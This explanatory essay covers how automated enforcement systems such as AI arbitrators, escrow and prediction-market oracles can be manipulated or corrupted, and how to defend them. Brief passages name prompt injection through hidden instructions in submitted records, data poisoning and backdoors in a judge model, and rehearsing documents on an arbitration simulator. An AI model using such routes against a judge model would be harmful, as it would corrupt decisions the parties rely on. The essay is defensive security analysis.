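# How automated enforcement and arbitration systems can be subverted, and how to protect them

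## Automated enforcement systems and the two ways to subvert them

An automated enforcement system checks whether the parties to an agreement have kept it and then carries out the consequences, such as releasing or withholding money, without asking for their consent again. Escrow services, contracts written as software and online arbitration all do this in some form. In some of them, an AI model now reads the evidence and decides the case, or at least drafts the decision. People often fail to reach agreements that would leave everyone better off because nobody can credibly promise to keep them. Economists and political scientists call this the commitment problem, and automated enforcement is appealing because it addresses it.

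### A promise that it pays to break

Suppose two fishing companies, A and B, share a bay and agree to land at most 100 tonnes each this season. The table gives invented profits in millions of dollars, with company A's first.

| | B keeps the quota | B overfishes |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the quota** | 6, 6 | 1, 8 |
| **A overfishes** | 8, 1 | 3, 3 |

Whatever B does, A earns 2 more by overfishing (8 instead of 6 if B does not overfish, 3 instead of 1 if B does). B faces the same choice, so both overfish and earn 3 each when they could have earned 6. Talking does not help much, since a company that means to cheat will make the same promise as one that does not.

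Each company now gives a deposit of 4 to an automatic judge at the harbour, which returns the money only if the company stayed within its quota. Overfishing against an honest partner now earns 8 − 4 = 4, less than the 6 from keeping the quota. Overfishing against a cheat earns 3 − 4 = −1, less than the 1 from keeping the quota. Keeping the quota is better in both cases, and each company can see that this is also true for the other. The deposit is a commitment mechanism, an arrangement that makes a promise believable by penalising whoever breaks it or by making it impossible to break.

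That arithmetic assumes a judge that never errs. Let *p* be the chance that the judge confiscates a cheat's deposit and *q* the chance that it confiscates an honest company's. Cheating then adds an expected cost of (*p* − *q*) × 4, and the promise holds only while this exceeds the gain from cheating, which is 2. With *p* = 0.95 and *q* = 0.05, the added cost is 3.6, well above 2. If A learns to fool the judge more often than not, so that *p* for A drops to 0.4, the added cost falls to 1.4 and overfishing becomes profitable again.

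B is now worse off than if the two had never signed. The deposit still makes B keep to the quota, so B earns about 1, whereas it would have earned 3 if both had openly overfished. B therefore has good reason to refuse the agreement if it even suspects that A can subvert the judge. Also, if a confiscated deposit goes to the other company, each company has a motive to make an honest rival look guilty.

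### Five parts, and an attack on each

The enforcement system is the whole automated mechanism, including the people who run it. It has five parts.

| Part | In the fishing agreement | What an attack could look like |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | The quota and the definition of a landed catch | Someone changes the definition after signing, so that part of the catch no longer counts |
| Evidence | Harbour scales and landing records | A company rigs the scales or submits forged records |
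| Judge | An AI model that compares the records with the quota | A company hides an instruction to the model in a record, or plants misleading examples in its training data |
| Execution | Software that returns or confiscates the deposit | A thief takes the key that authorises payments, or an attacker delays confiscation until the money is gone |
| Operators | Staff and suppliers who can amend the system | A company bribes, threatens or impersonates an administrator |

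A judge model is an AI model that reads the evidence and decides whether the parties kept the agreement. If the agreement is a software contract, its oracle is the source or procedure that supplies it with information about events in the world. An operator is anyone who can change, pause or override the system, including the company that hosts it and the developer that ships updates to its model. Operators can usually access the other four parts, which makes them an attractive target even when everything else works properly.

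### Manipulable and corruptible

A system is manipulable if false or crafted inputs can lead it to a wrong decision without altering the system itself. It is corruptible if someone can change its rules, model or operators so that it serves an adversary. Forged landing records and rigged scales are manipulation because they falsify only the data that reaches the system. So is prompt injection, in which an attacker places text in material a model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction. Bribing the administrator is corruption, as is data poisoning, in which someone plants material in a model's training data to change its later behaviour.

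An auditor investigating a suspicious decision can feed the same evidence to a copy of the system saved when the parties signed. If the copy makes the same mistake, the evidence is probably the cause. If it decides differently, something in the live system has probably changed. One comparison is not enough, because a judge model's decisions may vary from run to run. The check also can't detect tampering that happened before the parties saved the copy, because both versions would be corrupted. A backdoor, which is planted behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present, would show up identically in each.

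Anyone entitled to submit a document can attempt manipulation, but it has to work again in each new case. Corruption normally requires access or influence, but a single success can decide cases for years.

Two other kinds of failure resemble these but need separate treatment. An honest error is a wrong decision that nobody tried to cause, such as when the judge misreads a smudged landing slip. A designer can estimate the rate of honest errors from a sample of past cases, but can't infer much from it about deliberate attacks, because an adversary picks the cases. A party that discovers which slips the judge misreads and starts smudging them is manipulating the judge. A loophole is a flaw in the agreement, which the judge applies correctly. If the agreement counts only fish landed at the harbour and A transfers half its catch to another ship at sea, the judge is right to find that A complied.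 The remedy is to draft the agreement better, since securing the judge would not close the loophole.

### Arbitrators, networks and simple devices

How exposed an enforcer is to either weakness depends partly on its form. Anni Leskelä's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, written at the Center on Long-Term Risk, compares forms that advanced AI systems might use to make agreements with one another when none of them dominates and no outside law binds them all. The setting is speculative, but three of the forms already have modest counterparts.

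One is a central arbitrator. The agents cannot read each other's intentions, so they pool resources to build a system that can, because it has vastly more computing power. It would probably have no goals of its own, and the agents that benefit from it would pay for its upkeep. Leskelä mainly considers an arbitrator that checks in advance whether a promise is sincere. The harbour judge instead checks conduct afterwards and penalises breaches, a role she mentions but largely sets aside.

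She argues that agents could trust such an arbitrator if several of them, similar in capability, built it together. Each could then be fairly confident that no single agent had secretly biased it, because the others would have been watching and would have noticed.

This is a reasonable argument against corruption by one party during construction, but it depends heavily on the words "similar capability". When discussing agents that inspect each other's internal workings, Leskelä observes that differences in competence, or even local blind spots, could make concealment viable. The same would apply to builders inspecting each other's work. The argument also doesn't cover several builders acting together against an outsider, or an operator who later alters the arbitrator. Leskelä also thinks an arbitrator might arise without joint construction, if a single agent that others find unusually credible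 sets one up for its own advantage.

The weaknesses Leskelä admits concern feasibility more than security. Nobody knows how much more capable than its subjects the arbitrator would have to be. Human researchers still mostly fail to understand the 302-neuron nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*, despite having vastly more neurons themselves, so greater capacity alone may not be enough to read another mind. The arbitrator would probably have to rely on an agent's history and on small inconsistencies in its behaviour. It would also be expensive, and it would have to keep growing as its subjects do. The gains from the agreements it makes possible might not cover its cost, although Leskelä thinks the need for it could be temporary if early agreements lock in a cooperative state.

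A network of mutual verifiers is meant to provide the same service with fewer resources. Suppose A trusts B because they share many components, and B trusts C because they have a long history, but A and C are strangers. A and C can then verify their agreement through B. Agents in larger networks could sell such checks to one another, and cooperative game theory has formulas (the Myerson value is the standard one) that give a larger share of the joint gains to agents who connect others. Leskelä calls the step from this sketch to practical scenarios shaky, since the trust links must already exist for reasons largely outside anyone's control. The network also has a security problem, because an adversary in the three-agent example needs to win over only B.

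The third form is a simple automatic device whose workings are plain from the outside. Leskelä's examples include Soviet nuclear control systems that sensor readings alone could presumably trigger, and companies that irreversibly invest in one strategy. Such a device exercises no judgement, so nobody can persuade it to act differently. But it handles unforeseen events badly, and Leskelä points to mistaken nuclear near-launches, some caused by unusual weather. Most interesting contracts are also too complicated for such a device to represent. Even if the device is sturdy, an intelligent party can arrange its surroundings so that it triggers, or fails to trigger, at the wrong moment. This is manipulation in its purest form, because the attacker changes only what the device senses.

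### An AI arbitrator at work

The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a not-for-profit body that has run private dispute resolution in the United States since 1926, operates something close to a central arbitrator for small commercial disputes. On November 3, 2025, it announced in *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* that its AI arbitrator was open to construction disputes between two parties who both opt in and argue entirely in writing. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *AI Arbitrators Have Now Arrived (At Least in Some Cases)!* (2025), described it as the first AI tool that a major arbitral institution had deployed to generate awards, and noted that the documents-only limit excludes cases that depend on a witness's credibility. Claims were capped at $25,000 at that stage, according to another law firm, Miller Canfield, in *The AI Arbitrator Is Here*.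 The AAA developed the system with McKinsey's AI arm, QuantumBlack, trained it on more than 1,500 of its own construction awards, and refined it with expert-labelled examples, according to its September announcement, *AAA-ICDR® to Launch AI-Native Arbitrator, Transforming Dispute Resolution* (2025).

The American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), in force since February 18, set out the procedure. A claimant pays $2,500 to file. Once the respondent has agreed to the process, the claimant gets ten business days to submit arguments and evidence, then the respondent gets ten, and then the claimant gets another ten. The AI summarises the submissions, and the parties correct or comment on the summaries. The AI then drafts an award with brief reasons. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, can approve, edit or rewrite any part of it, and signs the award. After that, the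 parties can ask only for the correction of clerical, typographical and calculation errors.

*Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*, an AAA explainer from October 2025, makes the human arbitrator responsible for catching the AI's errors. The parties cannot help much. According to the AAA's current page *AI Arbitrator*, they see the summaries but not the AI's analysis of the key issues or its draft award. Catching errors therefore depends largely on whether the arbitrator checks the draft against the documents or only checks that it reads well.

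Set against the five parts, the design looks like this:

- **Rules.** Only the AAA may interpret them, and it can amend them. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2025), the launch version, lacked the round of replies on counterclaims that the February text provides. Whichever version is in force on the filing date governs the case, which protects parties against changes midway.
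- **Evidence.** The AI and the human arbitrator consider only what the parties submit. Every document they weigh therefore comes from someone with a stake in the result.
- **Judge.** The AI drafts the award and also selects, from the AAA's roster, the human who will review it. A party can object on grounds such as bias and get a replacement, whom the AI again selects. If an adversary corrupted the model, this power over the choice of reviewer would be worth having.
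- **Execution.** Any federal or state court with jurisdiction can enter judgment on a binding award.
- **Operators.** The AAA or the human arbitrator may step in to direct the AI "as needed", and the AAA may assign its responsibilities to any member of its staff.

This shows where someone would try to misuse the system, but it doesn't suggest that anyone has. In March 2026 the American Arbitration Association also released a Resolution Simulator, which applies the AI arbitrator's reasoning to one party's submissions and returns a simulated decision. The simulator is a sensible aid to settlement, but it would also let a dishonest party test different versions of its documents and then file the one that works best.

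Use has been slow to start. The law firm Quinn Emanuel reported in *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) that the system had issued no awards by March 2026, partly because both sides must agree to use it. The American Arbitration Association (AAA) was already advertising decisions 20–25% faster and at least 35% cheaper in October 2025, before launch, so those figures first came from testing, not decided cases. In mid-May, Quinn Emanuel still described the service as limited to construction disputes. The AAA now also offers it for two-party, documents-only commercial cases, an expansion that apparently came later in 2026.

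The human signature also matters legally. In *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (Bloomberg Government, 2026), Amy Schmitz, a law professor at Ohio State University, says that a purely AI-made award might not be enforceable under the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925. David Horton of UC Davis adds that the Act lets courts overturn awards only on narrow grounds, such as bias, misconduct or an arbitrator exceeding their powers, and that courts generally cannot examine the reasoning. Once an arbitrator has signed a manipulated draft, a judge may therefore have no occasion to examine how it was produced.

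### A contract that settles on a published number

A prediction market contract is much closer to Leskelä's simple device. It pays a dollar if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise. One trader might pay 40 cents for the "yes" side while another pays 60 cents for "no", and the exchange holds the full dollar until the outcome is known, so neither can refuse to pay after losing. Kalshi, a US exchange, has listed such contracts on the day's highest temperature in New York, with the National Weather Service's daily climate report as the data source.

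The contract's terms fix the threshold, the source and the time in advance, and usually also cover late or revised publication. When the report appears, the exchange settles the contract by comparing the published figure with the threshold and paying the winning side. The report serves as the oracle and the comparison serves as the judge. Because the comparison involves only two numbers, arguments and hidden instructions cannot affect it.

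However, the contract pays according to the reported temperature, not the actual one. If the thermometer reads a degree too high, the wrong traders collect, and they are entitled to the money under the terms. An adversary would therefore target the station, the people who publish its readings, or the exchange staff who apply the terms. Relying on the station is awkward because the agency that runs it is not a party to the contract and may not know how much money depends on a tenth of a degree.

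Many events that people want to bet on, such as whether a ceasefire has held, have no official number that could settle the bet. Some markets send disputes over these events to a vote among holders of a particular crypto token, so the outcome depends on human judgement again.

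## Working out who would attack and what an attack is worth

The designer of an enforcement system needs to know how much money depends on each part, from the thermometer to the judge, because that amount determines who would bother to attack it and how much protection is enough.

### When an attack pays

On average, an attack pays when

*pG* > *C* + *dF*

Here *p* is the chance that the attack succeeds and the attacker keeps the proceeds, *G* is the gain, *C* is the cost of mounting the attack, *d* is the chance that the attacker is caught, and *F* is the penalty. *Rational Censorship Attack* (2025) applies much the same test to blockchains, and counts a system as insecure if some attack on it would be profitable.

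Suppose a forged invoice would win a party $20,000 and works 60% of the time, so *pG* is $12,000. The forgery costs $500, and one forger in ten is caught and pays $50,000, so the right-hand side, the forger's expected cost, is $5,500 and forgery is profitable. If reviewers caught one forger in four, the expected cost would rise to $13,000 and forgery would lose money, even if it still worked 60% of the time.

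The attacker's gain is usually the easiest term to bound, since the sums in dispute are on file. That bound can be too low if the attacker also profits outside the case, for example by betting on the result. To estimate the cost of an attack, a designer can hire testers and record what they spend before they get in. The figure goes out of date quickly, because an attack that took an expert a month takes little work once somebody publishes the method.

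The penalty is written in a contract or a statute, but an attacker can lose only the assets that a court can reach. The chance of success, *p*, is harder to estimate. An attacker who can rehearse, as a dishonest party might with the American Arbitration Association's simulator, will keep trying versions of the attack until one works, so it's safer to assume that *p* is close to 1.

The chance of detection, *d*, is usually a guess, because a list of caught attackers omits the ones who got away. An operator can improve the guess by slipping doctored files into the caseload. If reviewers catch 30 out of 100, then *d* is about 0.3 for forgeries of that type, though a real attacker may well use another. When the guesses are poor, the designer should check whether the attack would still lose money with *p* at 1 and *d* at 0.

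Deterrence depends on the attacker's own estimate of these numbers. A secret alarm raises the real chance of detection but discourages nobody, so an operator that wants to deter attacks has to let people know that it checks.

### One case or five hundred

A hypothetical system decides 10,000 disputes a year, each worth $20,000, and its defences cost $100,000 to beat. The table gives the chance of success at which each attack breaks even if penalties are ignored.

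| Attack | Largest gain | Break-even chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Tamper with one case | $20,000 | None: it loses money even if it always works |
| Reuse one trick in 50 cases | $1 million | 10% |
| Tilt 5% of cases for a year | $10 million | 1% |
| Tilt 5% of cases for three years | $30 million | 0.33% |

The defence deters anyone who wants to influence a single award, but it does little to deter someone who can influence 500 awards a year. Even single cases are protected only if the attacker has to pay the $100,000 each time. If that money buys a method that works on any case file, the attacker recovers it after five cases.

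The gains in the table are upper limits. An attacker who would have won half of the tilted cases anyway gains $5 million a year instead of $10 million. Someone must also be able to collect the gains, such as a company that appears in hundreds of disputes or a broker who sells favourable awards to the parties.

Tilting many awards is also easier to notice. If all 500 wrong awards in 10,000 cases favour claimants, the claimants' win rate rises by five percentage points, whereas chance would typically move it by about half a point. But an attacker who helps some claimants and some respondents can leave that rate unchanged.

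Penalties alone are unlikely to stop the larger attack. With an even chance of success, tilting 5% of cases for a year is worth $5 million on average. If the operator catches half of such attackers, the penalty has to reach $9.8 million to make the attack unprofitable, and many attackers don't have that much to lose.

Reducing the gain looks more promising. If a monthly audit finds the tilt and the operator can recover the money, the attacker keeps at most one month's proceeds, about $830,000. If the designer also raises the cost of beating the system to $1 million, the attack loses money even when it always works and carries no penalty.

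### One large target or many small ones

If the same caseload were divided among 100 independent arbitrators, tilting 5% of one arbitrator's cases would produce five wrong awards worth $100,000 in total, so a defence that costs $100,000 to beat would be just enough. Centralising the caseload doesn't change the total amount in dispute, but it lets one successful attack reach all of it.

Centralization also gives the operator more to sell. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) discusses mechanisms that let AI agents bind themselves to agreements. It cites the antitrust litigation over Google's advertising auctions as a reminder that trusting a single powerful mediator is risky even when its long-term reputation is at stake.

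The opposing argument is that good security has a large fixed cost. Suppose a competent security team costs $2 million a year and raises the cost of beating the system to $20 million. A central system with 10,000 cases a year would pay $200 per case for the team. An arbitrator with 100 cases a year would pay $20,000 per case, which is the whole sum in dispute, so it would not hire one.

*Trust at Scale* (Budish 2024) makes a general version of this argument. The same police can protect many banks, provided that robbers don't attack them all at once. Courts deter far more crimes than they try, because the threat of prosecution is often enough. Both are largely fixed costs to society, so the cost per transaction falls as transactions increase.

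Splitting the caseload among many arbitrators may also achieve less than it seems to, because arbitrators that license the same AI model share its weaknesses. A trick that fools one will probably fool the rest. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) raises a similar concern about financial trading, where a few leading models could end up making decisions for a vast number of seemingly diverse agents.

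On balance, the case for one well-funded system seems stronger, but only if its operator spends on security in proportion to the value of what the system decides. A central system with a small arbitrator's defences is the worst of these arrangements. It is easy to end up with one, because a caseload can grow tenfold without anyone revisiting the security budget.

### Why blockchain security scales with the prize

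Bitcoin is an extreme case because its protocol relies almost entirely on making attacks costly. It keeps a ledger of payments without a central operator. Computers called miners compete to add the next block of transactions, about every ten minutes, and the winner collects a reward. If two versions of the ledger conflict, the network accepts the one with more computing work behind it. Someone with more computing power than all the honest miners combined can therefore pay for goods, replace the ledger with a version in which the payment never happened, and spend the same coins again.

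Budish works out the price of preventing this in three steps.

1. Miners keep joining until their costs use up the reward. If *N* units of computing power cost *c* each per block, and the reward per block is *R*, then *Nc* = *R*.
2. An attacker who runs *A* times the honest computing power for the time of *t* blocks pays *A* × *Nc* × *t*. To deter the attack, this has to exceed the gain *G*.
3. Substituting *R* for *Nc* gives *R* > *G* / (*A* × *t*).

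In his base case, the cheapest attack uses 1.43 times the honest computing power for about 14 blocks, so *A* × *t* is about 20. The reward for every block must therefore be at least 5% of what an attack would earn. Deterring an attack that would earn $1 billion costs $50 million every ten minutes, or about $2.6 trillion a year. Deterring one that would earn $40 billion would cost roughly the world's GDP each year.

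The cost of security grows in direct proportion to the value of an attack because the computing power running at any moment protects the blockchain only at that moment. Budish compares this to guarding a bank with a very large number of security guards and no police or courts. Security could be even weaker than this implies, because the attacker also collects mining rewards during the attack. Those rewards cover the entire expense if the attacker faces no extra costs and the currency keeps its value, though Budish considers those conditions unrealistic. For blockchains whose computation also has commercial value, *The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2026) likewise finds that, in competitive equilibrium, the cost of a majority attack is proportional to the value of the block reward.

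### What changes when someone can punish the attacker

In the pure form of Bitcoin that Budish analyses, *dF* is zero because nobody identifies the attacker and no court enforces the ledger, so only the cost of an attack can deter it. Budish estimates that the same security would cost about 2,500 times less if the attacker also stood to lose its equipment.

A collapse in Bitcoin's price could cause this by making specialised mining chips nearly worthless, but it would ruin honest miners too. *On the Viability of Open-Source Financial Rails* (Leshno, Pass and Shi, 2024) points out that a collapse is also a poor deterrent for small miners, who suffer the loss whether or not they took part in the attack.

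Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency, is designed to punish only the participants who break its rules. Each participant locks up a deposit, called a stake. A block becomes final when holders of two-thirds of all stake sign it. If two conflicting blocks both become final, holders of at least one-third of the stake must have signed both. Their signatures prove that they did, and the protocol destroys their deposits.

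Budish, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden prove in *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus* (2024) that such targeted punishment can work if the attacker holds less than two-thirds of the stake and messages always arrive within a known time. If delays have no known limit, no protocol can guarantee this punishment against an attacker with a third or more of the stake, who may sell it before honest participants notice the fraud.

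The same conditions apply to any enforcement system that takes deposits. Someone has to be able to prove who cheated before the cheat withdraws its money, and the cheat must not control whoever confiscates the deposit. If the harbour judge returns the fishing companies' deposits on the last day of the season and the audit of landing records takes another month, a cheat can get its deposit back before the audit is finished.

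Leshno and colleagues argue that security may have little to do with spending. In their modified version of Bitcoin's protocol, each computer waits long enough to learn whether any other computer has seen a conflicting record before it makes a record final, and never reverses it afterwards. They prove that even an attacker with unlimited resources cannot make honest computers finalise conflicting records. However, the system halts when it cannot proceed safely, and needs help from its user community to restart. In the attack calculation, *p* is therefore zero for fraud, but an attacker who only wants to stop the system could still succeed.

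In arbitration between named companies, unlike in Bitcoin, the operator knows who the parties are, contracts can specify penalties, and courts can collect them, so spending on security doesn't have to rise in step with the value of the cases. But Sun and colleagues warn that monitoring and penalties fall short when a few payoffs are extremely large, and cite a $20 million loss from an exploited commitment. A company with $1 million in assets has little more to fear from a $10 million fine than from a $1 million one. If nobody can identify the attacker, then by Budish's arithmetic security spending must again rise with the value of the cases.

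### Five adversaries

| Adversary | Access | Budget | Usual aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party to a case | Its own submissions, and sometimes the records or sensors behind them | Up to the sum in dispute, or far more if it appears in many cases | To win |
| Outsider with a side bet | Public data sources and anyone it can persuade or pay | Up to the payout on the bet | A particular result, whoever it helps |
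| Insider | Rules, logs, model settings or payment keys | Small, but little is needed | Money, revenge or loyalty to someone else |
| Supplier | Model updates, hosting or hardware | Large | To favour itself or a client |
| State | Any of the above, through hacking, pressure or legal compulsion | Larger than most commercial systems can match | Strategic advantage or disruption |

A party to the dispute is the easiest attacker to punish, because it has a name, a contract and often a deposit. An outsider may have none of these, and the case file doesn't show what an outsider would gain. A $20,000 dispute over whether a cargo arrived could settle $5 million in bets, and a trader who has bet on the temperature in Paris may not care about any contract except their own. The designer should therefore search for markets, insurance policies and other contracts whose payouts depend on the system's decisions.

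Insiders can attack easily, so most of the deterrence has to come from detection. Sun and colleagues describe an intermediary that vouches for the settings AI agents are running. The intermediary can take bribes to misreport those settings without risk, because no single agent can provide evidence of cheating. An arbitration clerk whose changes leave no trace can also take bribes without risk. A party with $10 million at stake can bribe an employee, so the designer should judge the threat from insiders by the budget of the richest person who might pay them, not by the insiders' own money.

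A supplier can reach every customer through one update. If it serves 50 systems like the one in the example, tilting 5% of cases in all of them is worth $500 million a year. It could also lose all its future business, which is a strong deterrent as long as customers could detect the tampering and trace it to the supplier.

Weighing an attacker's gains against its expenses and penalties is of limited use when the attacker is a state. Fines and prosecutions rarely deter states, and their gains may have no dollar value. A commercial operator probably can't make an attack too expensive for a determined government, so it may do better to focus on detecting the attack and limiting what it can change.

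### Attackers who want the system stopped or discredited

Some adversaries don't care who wins the cases. A competitor may want the service to look unreliable, and a party that regrets signing an agreement may want to discredit the judge, since that could free the party from the agreement without an open breach. Budish considers an attacker who bets that a cryptocurrency's price will fall and then attacks the currency to make it fall. He cites the Bitcoin futures outstanding on the major crypto exchanges in April 2024, about $24 billion, as a rough measure of what such a bet could earn.

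Stopping a system can also be much cheaper than corrupting it. Budish calculates that an attacker with over a third of Ethereum's stake could halt the network for a day at a cost of 0.09% of the honest stake, or for a week at 4.68%. The penalty for not responding starts low because a participant that stops responding may have an ordinary network failure.

An attacker may want to block only certain messages. *Rational Censorship Attack* argues that a majority attack to keep transactions off a blockchain becomes extremely cheap if participants follow their financial interests. In arbitration, an attacker could similarly keep a rival's evidence from arriving before the deadline.

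Individual parties usually gain little from delay. A respondent who owes $20,000 and would otherwise borrow at 12% a year saves $200 for each month the system is down. The designer should worry more about people with large positions outside the system, and should check that the defences against biased decisions don't help these people disrupt it. For example, if one suspicious document suspends all cases, a saboteur can halt the system by submitting one.

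### The record to keep

This work should produce a short written record of the assets, the adversaries, and each adversary's access and potential gain. Part of the record for the example system might look like this.

| Asset | Adversary and access | Estimated gain | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single $20,000 award | A party, through its submissions | At most $20,000, plus any side bets | Automate |
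| The model that drafts every award | A supplier, or an employee it bribes, through updates | $10 million a year, or $830,000 with monthly audits | Raise the cost of attack to $1 million before launch |
| A rare $3 million dispute | A party working with an insider | At least $3 million | Send to human arbitrators |
| The service's availability | A competitor, through its public website | Unknown | Keep a manual procedure ready |

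The designer should note beside each number whether it is a measurement, a derived upper limit or a guess. The record also needs a date and a trigger for revision, such as a 50% rise in caseload. When the caseload rises, an attacker can gain more from biasing cases without spending more on the attack.

A decision is too valuable to automate if an attacker could expect to profit from subverting it, which happens when *G* exceeds (*C* + *dF*) / *p*. If an attack costs $100,000, is certain to succeed and carries no penalty, the limit is $100,000 per decision. For larger sums, the designer can split the payment into instalments or delay it until after an audit, and otherwise leave the decision to people.

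Irreversible decisions belong on the list whatever the result of the calculation, and there will be pressure to leave them off. Hammond and colleagues observe that some commitments are credible only to the extent that a human cannot intervene, so a party can gain by removing the human. They cite the Soviet Perimeter system, which was built to guarantee nuclear retaliation if the leadership were incapacitated. Once triggered, it would have left little chance for anyone to override it.

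Adding a person who can stop the system may not be enough. In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an automated US missile defence system shot down a British plane and killed both people on board. The operators had one minute to override the system, and they trusted it. A human reviewer of a high-value award therefore needs enough time to reach an independent decision, and evidence that doesn't come only from the system under review.

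## Securing the sensors, data feeds and documents used as evidence

Even a sound judge will decide wrongly if its evidence is false. The instruments and people that supply the evidence are often easier to reach than the judge, and those in charge of them rarely expected anyone to make money by misleading them.

### A thermometer at Charles de Gaulle airport

Polymarket, a prediction market, used to settle bets on the day's highest temperature in Paris with readings from one weather station that Météo-France, the national weather service, runs at Charles de Gaulle airport. *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*, by Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, reports that the reading jumped to 22°C at about 7 p.m. on April 6, 2026, after averaging 18°C that afternoon, and then dropped back.

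The station's temperature reading jumped again on April 15. According to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026), it reached 18.8°C in the late afternoon and began to fall, then climbed from 16.9°C to 21.9°C in 12 minutes while the humidity fell sharply. The contracts for the two days attracted about $1.4 million in bets, and each drew more than double the usual volume.

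DL News' *Polymarket bettors bag big win betting on the weather* reports that an account less than a month old won nearly $14,000 on April 6 from a $735 bet on a higher temperature. Michigan Public's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) reports that another trader staked $119 on April 15 and made a profit of $21,398. Those odds imply about a 0.6% chance of that outcome. The stake was 20 times the trader's typical bet, and the trader later deleted the account.

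Members of Infoclimat, a French weather association, flagged the first spike the same evening. Ruben Hallali, a meteorologist whose company certifies weather data for insurance policies, also reported the anomalies to Météo-France. He told DL News that the jump did not appear in any neighbouring observation. But these observers had no way to delay a payment, and Polymarket kept using the station until April 19, when it switched to one at Le Bourget airport, where the thermometer was also exposed to tampering.

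Météo-France inspected the station and complained to the airport police, citing physical findings on an instrument as well as the sensor data. Forum users speculated about a battery-powered hair dryer, but the authorities have not confirmed a cause. The Paris prosecutor's cybercrime unit opened an investigation on May 4 and gave it to France's cybercrime office, according to ANJ's *Promotion of illegal gambling services* (2026), a July 17 notice from the French gambling regulator. The regulator named no suspect and wrote only that someone may have hacked the sensors. Nobody has publicly shown that the winning traders touched the station.

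If this was an attack, it cost almost nothing to mount and could pay thousands of dollars. ANJ noted that Polymarket did not verify users' identities on the platforms open to French and European users, so penalties offered little deterrence. The risk extended beyond the bettors on the other side, because pilots and air traffic controllers use the same readings for take-offs and landings.

### Sources that never agreed to settle anything

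The Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a Washington think tank, publishes an interactive map of the front lines in Ukraine, which Polymarket used to settle bets on whether Russia would capture particular towns. On November 15, 2025, somebody at ISW edited the map to show a Russian advance in Myrnohrad that had not happened. The bet on the town paid out, and the advance then disappeared from the map. Traders had put $1.3 million into that market, and a few stood to make profits of up to 33,000%, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout*.

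Published accounts disagree about when the map was edited. 404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting* reports that the advance was on the map just before 10:48 UTC on November 15, which is early morning in Washington. The Institute for the Study of War's *Statement on ISW Mapping Methodology* (2025) dates the edit to the following night. ISW called the edit unauthorised, apologised and gave no motive. It then removed a researcher's name from its maps and website. A source told Responsible Statecraft that ISW had fired him, which ISW has not confirmed.

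This was manipulation of Polymarket, though from ISW's side it looks more like corruption by an insider. A designer who relies on an outside source also takes on the risk that its staff will be bribed, and usually has no say in how they are supervised. ISW had not agreed to this use of its maps, and told 404 Media that it "strenuously objects" to people using them to settle bets.

The first defence is therefore to choose data providers that know the enforcement system relies on them. They can forbid their staff to bet on the figures they publish, keep the raw data, record who changed what, and warn the enforcement system when something looks wrong. The designer can put these duties in a contract, along with the date each figure becomes final.

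*Kalshi Teams Up With the Weather Co* (Gil, 2026) reports that The Weather Company's data will verify the outcomes of some of Kalshi's weather contracts. Trading in Kalshi's weather category is on pace for $1.1 billion a year. An attacker only has to control a thermometer to falsify an outcome, even though Gil describes weather as something people have very little control over. If The Weather Company takes a city's temperature from a single airport station, its involvement adds a reviewer, but that station is still the weak point. The company also has a commercial interest in the partnership, because it plans to show Kalshi's probabilities to some users of its website and app (Claims Journal, 2026).

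Adversaries can also threaten the people who report facts. In 2026 an Israeli journalist said that Polymarket users had pressured him to change a story about missile strikes outside Jerusalem. In *Hacking Polymarket*, the security technologist Schneier (2026) treats those threats and the suspected sensor tampering as the same kind of attack, aimed at whatever verifies the bet.

No payment should depend on one reporter's article. Requiring reports from two or three outlets with their own reporters gives people less reason to threaten any one of them. The designer also has to decide whether later corrections count, since accepting them gives the losing side a reason to demand one, while ignoring them lets honest mistakes stand. One compromise is to accept corrections only within a fixed period and only when a second source confirms them.

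The same problem arises in ordinary contracts that depend on a surveyor, a delivery driver or a site inspector. An operator can choose the inspector shortly before the visit and withhold the name from the parties until the inspector has submitted the report. These measures don't help if the trade is so small that everyone knows who will come.

### Why the median is safer than the mean

Suppose five thermometers around a city accurately read 18.0, 18.1, 18.2, 18.3 and 18.4°C. An attacker raises some of the readings by 5°C, starting with the coolest, which distorts the median most.

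| Thermometers raised by 5°C | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.2°C | 18.2°C |
| One | 19.2°C | 18.3°C |
| Two | 20.2°C | 18.4°C |
| Three | 21.2°C | 23.0°C |

If an attacker adds 5°C to the reading from one of five thermometers, the mean rises by 1°C, and if the attacker adds 50°C, it rises by 10°C. The median stays within the range of the honest readings until the attacker controls three thermometers, however extreme the false values are.

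If a contract pays $10,000 when the median temperature exceeds 18.25°C, one corrupted thermometer that moves the median from 18.2°C to 18.3°C triggers the full payout. The designer can reduce this risk by replacing the threshold with a gradual payout, such as $250 for each tenth of a degree above 16°C, up to 20°C. The maximum payout is still $10,000, but the same shift gains the attacker only $250.

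An attacker may also silence honest sources. If two of the five thermometers are false and the attacker cuts the connection to two honest ones, two of the remaining three are false, and so is the median. To withstand *f* false sources and *g* missing ones, a system that uses the median needs at least 2*f* + 1 + *g* sources. Five are therefore enough for one false and two missing, or for two false and none missing. If fewer than 2*f* + 1 reports arrive, the system should wait, although this gives an attacker an easy way to delay it.

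All this assumes that the attacker has to corrupt each source separately. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, an attacker who tries all five thermometers has about a 0.9% chance of corrupting three or more. But if one maintenance company holds the keys to all five enclosures, bribing it once may be enough. Before counting sources, a designer should find out who owns and services them, whose software they run and where they get their data, because five weather websites that republish the same airport reading are only one source.

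### A price that traders could push

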